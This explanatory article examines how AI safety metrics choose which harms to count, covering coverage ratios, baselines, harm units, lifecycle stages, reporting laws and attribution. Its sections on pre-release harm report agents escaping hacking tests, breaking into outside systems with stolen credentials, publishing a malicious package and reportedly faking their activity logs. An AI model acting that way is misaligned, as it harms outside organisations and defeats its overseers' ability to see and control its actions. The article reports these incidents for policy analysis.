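# Choosing safety metrics that cover the full range of harm from AI systems

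## Safety metrics, targets and the boundary of what they count

A safety metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity, measured by a set rule, that a company, regulator or researcher uses to track harm, or the risk of harm, from AI systems. Many are rates, such as the number of harmful answers a chatbot gives per million conversations. Every safety metric counts only some of the harm, so it can improve while total harm increases.

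A company that trains its own AI models could halve the rate of harmful answers in its chat product over a year while the total harm from its models rises. If use of the product tripled, the number of harmful answers would rise by 50% even at half the rate. Other firms might also build products on the model with weaker filters, or someone might take a copy, remove its safety training and use it for fraud. The company's metric would miss all these increases because it covers only one product and measures harm per answer.

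Two models with the same failure rate can differ widely in total harm just because one is used more. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. Two models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts, but one had an estimated 59% of the relevant use and the other 3%. After weighting for reach, severity and response quality, the researchers estimated that the first model's potential burden of harm was about 14 times the second's. These estimates are illustrative and rely on assumed usage, and they are not counts of teenagers who came to harm.

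### Harm, hazard and risk

People often use "harm", "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, but the words mean different things. A harm is a setback to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk is the chance that harm occurs, usually combined with its severity, as in the definition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

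Suppose a company gives a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, full access to its live customer database. The access is a hazard, and if the agent deletes the records, the deletion is a harm. The risk combines how likely the deletion is over some period with how much damage it would do.

The expected harm from an accident is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. An accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and would do 5,000 units of harm adds 5 units to the expected annual total, but in nearly every year it adds nothing to the recorded total.

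### Metrics, indicators and targets

A metric becomes a safety indicator when someone reports it regularly to inform decisions. A target is a value of the metric that someone has committed or is required to reach, with consequences for missing it. For example, harmful answers per million conversations is a metric, and the monthly figure reported to the company's board is an indicator. "Below 50 by December, or we delay the next release" is a target, and it gives staff a reason to change the number, which a monthly report alone may not do.

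*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) shows how a developer might derive a target from an estimate of risk. The developer breaks a harmful scenario into steps, assigns a probability to each, and works out how much risk remains after its safeguards. It then sets a threshold that the safeguards must meet to keep that risk within tolerance as the model becomes more capable, called a key control indicator threshold.

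Indicators also differ in timing. A lagging indicator records harm that has occurred, such as confirmed losses to fraud. A leading indicator records a condition that precedes harm, such as the share of agents with access they do not need. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction between actual harms, which it calls "AI incidents", and potential dangers, which it calls "AI hazards". Lagging indicators arrive late and do not cover events that have not yet happened. Leading indicators can arrive in time to help prevent harm, but their usefulness depends on how closely the condition they record is connected to it.

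AI developers rely mostly on leading indicators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) identifies benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as the main risk indicators currently suitable for modelling. It also describes incident reports and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

Benchmark results are only indirect evidence of harm. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, call capability testing an early indicator and use misinformation to explain its limits. A test can show that a model produces false statements. But who uses the product and how clearly it labels synthetic content affect whether those statements deceive anyone, and institutions such as fact-checkers affect whether they damage public knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want separate evaluations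 of the model's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its effects on wider systems.

In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 79% relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. They also warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve harm, since researchers have seldom established how the scale relates to real outcomes. A partial remedy is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often users make the relevant request, which estimates exposure to harmful responses but not the resulting injury. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. Because requests for hateful content are also more common, the estimated exposure per query is about six times higher for hateful content than for self-harm.

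Tests of whether leading indicators predict incidents have given mixed results. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reports simulations of organisations running AI agents without governance. Two of its proposed indicators were the "orphan ratio", for agents without a responsible owner, and the rate at which controls drift. In a medium-sized organisation, both had a correlation of about 0.6 with the incident rate a month later. The correlations were a little over 0.4 in a small organisation. In a large one they were about −0.47, apparently because the indicators kept rising after incidents had levelled off. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that a single warning threshold for every organisation would be unwise.

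Companies can be vague about their risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework whose "leading indicator assessment" named categories of benchmark but not the specific benchmarks or the scores that would signal high risk. The reviewers gave the framework 25% for defining its thresholds.

### Where the idea of a boundary comes from

Life cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from the extraction of raw materials, through manufacture and use, to disposal. The international standard ISO 14040 sets out the principles and framework, and ISO 14044 sets out the requirements. Both require the analyst to define a system boundary, the criteria that determine which processes are part of the system being studied. For an electric kettle, the boundary determines whether the assessment includes the copper mine, the power station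 that supplies the kitchen, and the landfill. A study that ended when the kettle left the factory would omit the electricity the kettle uses.

ISO 14044 allows an analyst to drop a life-cycle stage only if doing so does not significantly change the study's conclusions, and the analyst must state and explain the omission. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the 210 AI benchmarks they reviewed specified the risks they did not cover.

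Corporate emissions accounting starts from a company instead of a product. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting standards, sorts a company's emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys.
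- Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of what it sells. How far a company should answer for these is a matter of dispute.

Harmful answers in a developer's own chat product resemble scope 1 emissions, while harm from products that other firms build on its model resembles scope 3 emissions. The analogy is loose because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas a privacy breach and a cyberattack are different kinds of harm.

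A harm boundary is the rule for which harms count, by lifecycle stage, actor, type of harm and period. A full harm boundary includes every stage, actor and type of harm that matters to the total. "Full harm boundary" is a working term modelled on environmental accounting, not a legal category or a term from a technical standard. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines hazard, risk and risk management, but not full harm boundary or harm itself.

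The boundary supplies the denominator for coverage, the share of total harm that a metric captures:

*coverage = harm that the metric captures ÷ total harm inside the full boundary*

### The lifecycle stages and a worked example

Safety metrics for an AI model have to count harms that occur before the model exists. Workers collect, clean and label the data. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, includes poor labour practices at this stage among the "upstream harms" that fall within AI safety. Training and testing then consume energy, and an agent under test may damage systems outside its test environment.

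The developer may also use the model internally before any customer sees it. For this stage, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics that a count of harmful chat answers would not capture, including the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of the permissions that AI systems hold.

After release, harm can arise in the developer's own product or in products from other deployers, the firms that offer services built on the model, and some users set out to cause it. Harm can also come from copies of the model. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that training produces and that largely make up the model, can run or modify it without the developer's involvement. Developers take the possibility of theft seriously. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced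 models, finds commitments to protect the weights of more dangerous models in every policy it examined.

In an invented example, a developer causes 100 units of expected harm a year from these sources. Metric A counts harmful answers in the developer's own chat product. Metric B also counts harm from other firms' products and from deliberate misuse.

| Source of harm | Expected harm per year | Counted by metric A | Counted by metric B |
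|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data collection and labelling | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Training and testing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal use | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers in its own chat product | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Other firms' products built on its model | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deliberate misuse | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Copied, modified or stolen models | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **65** |

Metric A has 30% coverage and metric B has 65%. Each harm appears in only one row so that the same loss isn't counted twice. For example, fraud committed through the developer's chat product belongs under misuse, and fraud committed with a stolen copy belongs in the last row. The example also makes the large assumption that a single unit can express every kind of harm.

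If the developer halves the harm in its chat product and nothing else changes, metric A falls from 30 to 15 and total harm falls from 100 to 85. Total harm would return to 100 if the 70 units that metric A does not count rose by 15, or about a fifth. A successful year of sales to other firms could cause much of that rise.

### Broad and narrow conceptions of AI safety

The figure of 100 depends on an earlier decision about which harms AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this broad definition, bias and loss of privacy count alongside large-scale terrorism. They contrast it with what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems.

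Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the narrow view of safety separates problems with common causes. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text in their training data. They also argue that a field that judges each project by how much harm it prevents should prevent more harm than one that automatically puts present or smaller harms last. They worry, too, that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

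One objection to the broad view is that catastrophes would receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it would not. This seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that someone can compare the merits, which metrics make harder. A developer can count fraud from records but has no such records for a catastrophe that has not happened, so it could adopt a broad boundary, measure whatever was easiest to count, and end up giving catastrophe almost no weight.

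Fearnley and Habli describe traditional safety science as concentrating on harm to human health, property and the environment. In AI, "safety" has since come to include systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms such as damage to emotional wellbeing. They think that the wider usage encourages people to consider a system's whole lifecycle, but that a concept covering everything would give practitioners nothing to act on. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

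Institutions differ on which harms to cover, and some have changed their minds. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and so dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. The AI developer Anthropic uses both a broad framework, set out in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, and a Responsible Scaling Policy that deals specifically with catastrophic risks.

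The choice can change a metric's coverage a great deal. Suppose that 20 of the 100 units in the example come from possible catastrophes, 8 through deliberate misuse and 12 through copied, modified or stolen models. On the narrow view, only those 20 units count. Metric B captures 8 of them, so its coverage drops from 65% to 40%, and metric A's drops from 30% to zero.

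## What counts as harm and how it is put on one scale

The example's total of 100 units combines very different harms, such as a drained bank account, a leaked medical record and a death. To calculate it, someone has to decide how each person would have fared without the AI system, what unit to use, and how to add up the harm to different people. Each decision can change the total, and therefore a metric's coverage, even if the AI system's behavior stays the same.

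### Worse off than otherwise

Under the counterfactual definition of harm, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition. If an AI agent deletes a photographer's archive, the harm is the difference between how well off she is now and how well off she would be with the archive intact.

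The definition can miss harm when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a message that tricks a pensioner out of $1,000. Without that chatbot, he would have immediately used a rival to write an equally good message. The pensioner would have lost the money either way, so on this definition the first chatbot did her no harm.

The counterfactual definition can also miss harm when two systems act together. Suppose two AI agents from different firms control the same cold store, and both switch off the refrigeration at the same moment. The $10,000 of medicine inside spoils, but it would have spoiled even if one of the agents had done nothing, so neither agent did any harm under the counterfactual definition. Adding up the harm from each system would give a total of zero for a $10,000 loss.

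The philosopher Ben Bradley thought we should abandon the notion of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble", partly because of backup cases like the chatbot one. Others have tried to repair the notion with a better account of causation.

### Causal accounts of harm

Richens and colleagues compare what an agent did with a default action, such as doing nothing or following standard practice. They keep any backup's behaviour as it actually was. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Eve did not actually steal anything, so she does not steal anything in the comparison either. Bob would therefore have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone, which means Alice harmed him directly. By the same reasoning, the first chatbot's direct harm is $1,000, because the rival chatbot never wrote a message.

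Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also hold some facts fixed when they ask what would have happened otherwise. For them, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- It caused the actual outcome instead of one that would have been better for the person.
- The actual outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing.

The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. For example, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a country where tips are unusual.

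The cold store is harder because the second agent did switch off the refrigeration, so holding its behaviour fixed does not help. Richens and colleagues' approach still gives zero if it is applied to each agent separately. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two commands together are the cause, and each command is only part of it. The total should therefore include the $10,000 once, as harm from the pair. Dividing it between the two firms requires a separate attribution rule.

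Both accounts depend heavily on the default. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, but the amount of harm depends on the comparison:

| | Patients harmed by treatment 1 | Patients harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
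| Richens and colleagues: compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues: compared with all the options, with a cure as the default | 16% | 20% |

With no treatment as the default, treatment 2 harms only half of the 20% of patients it kills, because the other half would have died anyway. The second row comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*. They count as harmed everyone whom treatment 2 kills and most of the 20% who die after treatment 1, since four in five of those would have survived with treatment 2. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody.

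The example also shows why a total of harm should not subtract benefits. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 saves 40% of all patients, who would otherwise have died, and kills 10%, who would otherwise have lived. Survival rises by 30 percentage points, and someone who recorded only that net gain would miss the deaths the treatment caused. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected wellbeing equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an analyst can report the two separately.

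### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The harm of a whole AI system is counted against a baseline, which is the equivalent of the default. Many developers now report marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline.

Suppose criminals with access to a new model would cause an expected $100 million in fraud losses over a year. The losses without the new model depend on what the criminals would use instead:

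| Baseline | Expected losses without the new model | Marginal losses from the new model |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI and no web search | $40 million | $60 million |
| Web search but no AI | $55 million | $45 million |
| The developer's previous model | $80 million | $20 million |
| The best rival model | $95 million | $5 million |

The developer could truthfully report $60 million or $5 million for the same model. The lower figure is useful for deciding whether to withhold this one model while its rival stays on sale, but it is a poor basis for a total. If two firms sell equally useful models, each can say that its model adds nothing compared with the other's, even though together they have raised fraud well above its level with web search alone. The same problem arose between two agents in the cold store example.

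Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Most mature safety-critical industries instead compare the risk before and after safeguards with limits set in advance. Some do use relative standards, as in European transport regulation, which requires that a new system add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues are most concerned about baselines that shift over time, which could let the absolute level of risk climb unnoticed. If two firms took turns releasing models, and each release added $5 million in losses compared with the other firm's latest model, ten releases would add $50 million, but no single report would show an increase of more than $5 million.

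Dropping baselines would also be a mistake, because every fraud in which a criminal used AI would then count as harm caused by AI, even if AI made no difference. A fixed, dated baseline, such as the tools available before a particular generation of models, is better for comparing totals over time. A developer can still report the marginal risk relative to rivals as well.

The harm a metric captures and the total harm must be measured against the same baseline. In the running example, deliberate misuse accounts for 15 of the 100 units. If 10 of those would have happened with web search alone, switching to a web-search baseline lowers the total to 90, assuming the other rows stay the same. The harm metric B captures falls from 65 units to 55, or 61% of the new total. Metric A's coverage rises from 30% to 33%, although it measures the same harm as before. A developer that changed the baseline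 only for the total would divide 65 by 90 and report 72% for metric B.

### Choosing a unit

A count of failures can differ from a count of harms. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that automated scoring classed 40% of one model's outputs as technical failures, while a single human reviewer found actionable harm in 0% of them.

Once the analyst has identified the harms, the unit can decide which system looks worst. Take three invented AI systems:

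| | Deaths | Healthy years of life lost | Financial losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical system | 1 | 40 | $1 million |
| Companion chatbot | 0 | 60 | $0.5 million |
| Investment adviser | 0 | 0 | $20 million |

Deaths are comparatively easy to define and hard to dispute, but a count of them records no harm from the chatbot or the investment adviser. Health-adjusted life years combine death with illness by treating a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy year. If the chatbot leaves 200 people depressed for a year, and each loses the equivalent of 0.3 healthy years, the total loss is 60 years, more than the 40 years lost by the patient who died. The 0.3 figure is a judgement about how bad depression is, and this unit leaves out the investors' savings.

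Analysts can measure harm from all three systems in money if they put a price on illness and death. The results then depend on those prices, and prices based on what people would pay to avoid a risk tend to give more weight to the rich. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high. It also works poorly for damage to public goods and for harms that nobody can quantify.

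Severity scores rate harm without putting a price on it. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scores incidents from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm. These scores are ordinal, which means that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding them up has no clear meaning, because the scores don't show how much worse each step is. In the tracker's ratings for direct financial harm, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents score 1 and ten score 5. Adding the scores as ordinary numbers would make the minor incidents outweigh the worst ten by 1,166 to 50, but if each step up the scale meant ten times as much harm, the worst ten would outweigh the minor ones by 100,000 to 1,166.

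Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, try to analyse these ratings without adding them up. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed, and the Gini index, which summarises that inequality in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several dimensions. The tracker rates each incident separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For each of the ten kinds of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each positive severity level in all three sets of ratings, and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the levels.

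Environmental harm was the most concentrated category, with an index of 0.461, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy. Malicious content was the least concentrated, at 0.359. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer examination, but they warn that a high value does not by itself mean that a harm is more severe, common or important.

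That warning matters more than the ranking. By their formula, the index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same severity rating in all three sets, and environmental harm is almost that concentrated. It also has the lowest values on their separate measure of how far the ratings lean towards the severe end. The likely explanation is that nearly every incident received the same low environmental rating. Keeping the dimensions apart preserves information that a sum would lose, but this index cannot provide the total needed for coverage.

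### Psychological, gradual and collective harms

Some harms are harder to observe and measure than physical damage, which makes them hard to count in any unit. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that assessments of AI should also include psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Their definition is deliberately broad, covering everything from passing frustration to a worsening mental illness. They judge a system by whether its overall risk is acceptable, so a chatbot that frustrates users would not automatically count as unsafe.

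They point out that regulators have already begun to count psychological harm from social media. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". Researchers also have better tools than before for assessing psychological risk, including more data on mental health.

Gradual harm may never produce an incident to report. Fearnley and colleagues describe Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner, though no single call would be to blame. Small effects on many people can also add up. If a companion app deprived each of a million users of a thousandth of a healthy year, or about nine hours, they would lose 1,000 healthy years in total, yet hardly any of them would think to complain.

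Fearnley and colleagues would leave out systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms or the entrenchment of discrimination, which they assign to the wider field of ethical AI. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on AI, and testing a model's outputs cannot reveal them directly. They are also hard to assess under the counterfactual definition, because nobody can observe the same society without AI, and removing any one system might change very little.

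This is a reasonable limit on what a safety engineer should have to certify. It is a weaker reason to leave systemic harm out of the total, since doing so in effect values it at zero and makes every metric's coverage look better. An analyst can use a range instead. If systemic harm in the running example is between 0 and 50 units, the total is between 100 and 150, and metric B's coverage is between 43% and 65%. The width of that range is useful to anyone considering relying on the metric.

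### Who bears the harm

Adding up harm hides who is hurt, even if the unit of harm is perfect. In their work on quantifying harm, Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The first policy harms people at random, while the second harms only members of a single disadvantaged group. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the second policy more harshly.

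Adding up harms can also let many trivial harms outweigh a grave one. If a headache counts for anything, some number of headaches must count for more than a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross combined this puzzle with one about small risks, in which five million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people ignore such a chance when it comes from something familiar, like driving, and exaggerate it when it comes from something new and frightening, like a poisonous gas. They therefore allow the calculation to weight probabilities as people do. This may explain public attitudes, but it is risky when adding up harm. Treating the one-in-a-million chance as zero would leave five expected deaths out of the total, and treating other small chances the same way could leave out tail harm, the harm from rare, very large events.

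They address unfair distribution by adding a penalty to the total whenever a listed group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set amount. Suppose all 1,000 victims live in a neighbourhood of 2,000 people. The average harm there is 0.5 units, compared with 0.01 for the whole population, so the penalty would apply if the threshold were 0.1. If the victims had been spread randomly across the population, about 20 of them would live in the neighbourhood and its average would also be about 0.01. Someone has to list the groups in advance and choose the threshold and the size of the penalty, and a group missing from the list gets no protection.

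A simpler reply to the objection is to keep the total and publish a breakdown beside it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 units in the running example fall on adults and 20 on children, and that metric B captures 64 of the adults' units and 1 of the children's. Its coverage is still 65% overall, but 80% for adults and 5% for children. A developer that saw only the overall figure would not know that the metric misses nearly all the harm to children. Few records contain the data needed for such a breakdown. The MIT tracker lists the parties harmed in each incident, but Giudici and colleagues note that the version they used does not attach severity ratings to those groups.

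## Which stages and whose actions fall inside the boundary

An analyst must also choose when to start counting and whose actions to include. Starting at a model's release is easiest, because the company then has users, logs and complaints, but in the running example it would leave out data collection, training, testing and internal use, which cause 20 of the 100 units. During 2026, agents that developers were still testing broke into the computers of several outside organisations, and a count that starts at release could miss all of that harm.

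### Harm before release

Data collection can harm people whose private information ends up in the training data, and workers who have to read and label disturbing material. Developers can prevent much of this harm through their choice of data and contractors, and contractors can through pay and working conditions. Privacy, copyright and labour laws cover parts of it, but leading developers' published safety frameworks generally do not, because they concentrate on catastrophes.

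Training uses electricity and water, and the power stations that supply it can pollute the air nearby. Training can also harm outsiders directly, because developers train agents by having them practise tasks on computers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an early case. On 13 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file and searched for it on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, using a Hugging Face user's access token that was exposed online. The harm was slight, but OpenAI did not learn how far such behaviour could go until months later.

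In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between the 11th and 13th. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

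The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, so a metric like A, which covers only the chat product, would have recorded nothing. Waiting to measure until release would not have helped either, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI had chances to prevent the breach. One of its teams saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff who investigated a security alert advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A harm total would also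 need an estimate of the losses the breach caused Hugging Face, its users and Modal's customer.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar events. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins at three organisations. That is about four runs in 100,000, a rate that might look reassuring in a monthly report. At one organisation, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. At another, a security company, a scanner ran a malicious software package that a model had published, and the model then stole credentials. At the third, a model compromised an application over the internet. The malicious package also ran on 14 other systems, which the count of three organisations seems to leave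 out.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so a metric based on victims' complaints would have missed them. Other cases may remain hidden. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more agent incidents across the major AI companies. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, no law in force in July required developers to disclose such events publicly.

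Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing code and running experiments. An agent with broad permissions could damage the company's systems or someone else's, and the developer may be the only party able to notice. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the gap between internal and public models may widen, and that governments need to know more about the internal ones. California already requires large developers to submit summaries to the state, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are confidential and don't have to mention lesser harms.

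### Harm after release

The developer controls the model, the filters and the user accounts in its own products, so it can measure and prevent much of the harm there. When another firm builds on the model, each company controls only part of the product. If a clinic connects a chatbot to its appointment system, the developer can correct the model's errors, but the clinic decides whether the chatbot can cancel appointments or only read them.

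Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give downstream developers and users a way to report them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The effort needed to trace distant harms limits how much these searches can find.

The user is the obvious culprit in deliberate misuse, but the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Company frameworks cover misuse that could lead to a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, more often than everyday fraud. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), includes cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight or evades control. An attack that did $2 billion of damage would probably fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the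 model.

### Where the laws set their cut-offs

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's revised RAISE Act defines these incidents the same way (New York State Senate, 2026). The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" instead, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it.

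| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Already in force |
| Stages | Development, storage, use and deployment | Same as California | Duties begin when a model is placed on the market; the Act excludes earlier research and testing |
| Severity | Death or bodily injury from loss of control or unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
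| Internal use | Developers' frameworks must cover it; large developers send risk summaries to the state | Same as California | No duty to report incidents with a model that is not on the market |
| Deadline for first report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

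Both American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It takes effect in January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

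The American laws cover most stages of a model's life but set a high threshold for severity. A developer would have to report losing control of a model if the model injured one person, but might not have to report a model that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody. Because the $1 billion threshold applies to single incidents, a hundred incidents that cost $20 million each could also go unreported, even though they would do $2 billion of damage in total.

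The European rules can apply to less severe harm, but only from a later stage. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy institute cep, points out that the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never put on the market. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part too. If it was on the European market at the time, its share of the harm would be harder to exclude.

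California's law probably did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach either, though the reason is open to dispute. KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was about hacking, and the exclusion appears only in the part of the law about deception and covers only tests designed to bring out that deception.

Arnold and Llerena explain the problem better. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none occurred. The fourth, deception, requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence from August strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts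 of their activity logs. Whether the breach showed materially greater catastrophic risk is still a matter of judgement.

A developer that used either law's cut-off as its harm boundary could therefore have reported no harm from the July breach. A legal cut-off determines when a government needs to know about an incident. There are good reasons not to report every small incident to a government, but they don't justify leaving small incidents out of a harm total.

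A company can also report an incident that caused little harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI filed a report with the EU about agents that had taken over a German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm and it was unclear which duty applied.

California may lower its threshold for reporting. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on extending reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of events that reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous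 fields or security failures, even if nobody has suffered harm, which would give governments earlier warning. A harm metric, though, needs to count these near misses separately from actual losses, because adding them together would confuse hazards with harms.

### Three ways to attribute the same harm

When several firms contribute to a harm, an attribution rule determines how much of it each firm reports. Suppose a developer's model misreads overtime rules. A software company uses the model in a payroll agent without adding a check, and a restaurant chain uses the agent to pay its staff. The workers lose $60,000 in the first month. The chain ignores their complaints, and they lose another $60,000 in the second.

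A control rule assigns the harm to whoever operates the system and can change or stop it. If that is the software company, it reports the full $120,000. This rule resembles scope 1 in emissions accounting.

A causal rule divides the harm among the firms whose failures it depended on. The first month's loss depended on the model's error and the missing check, so the developer and the software company are each assigned $30,000 of it. The second month's loss also depended on the chain ignoring the complaints, so all three are assigned $20,000 each. This split matches the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join.

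A benefit rule divides the harm in proportion to what each firm gains. If the developer receives 10% of the combined gains from the payroll agent, the software company 30% and the restaurant chain 60%, the rule assigns them the same shares of the harm.

| Attribution rule | Developer | Software company | Restaurant chain | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control | $0 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
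| Causal contribution | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Benefit | $12,000 | $36,000 | $72,000 | $120,000 |

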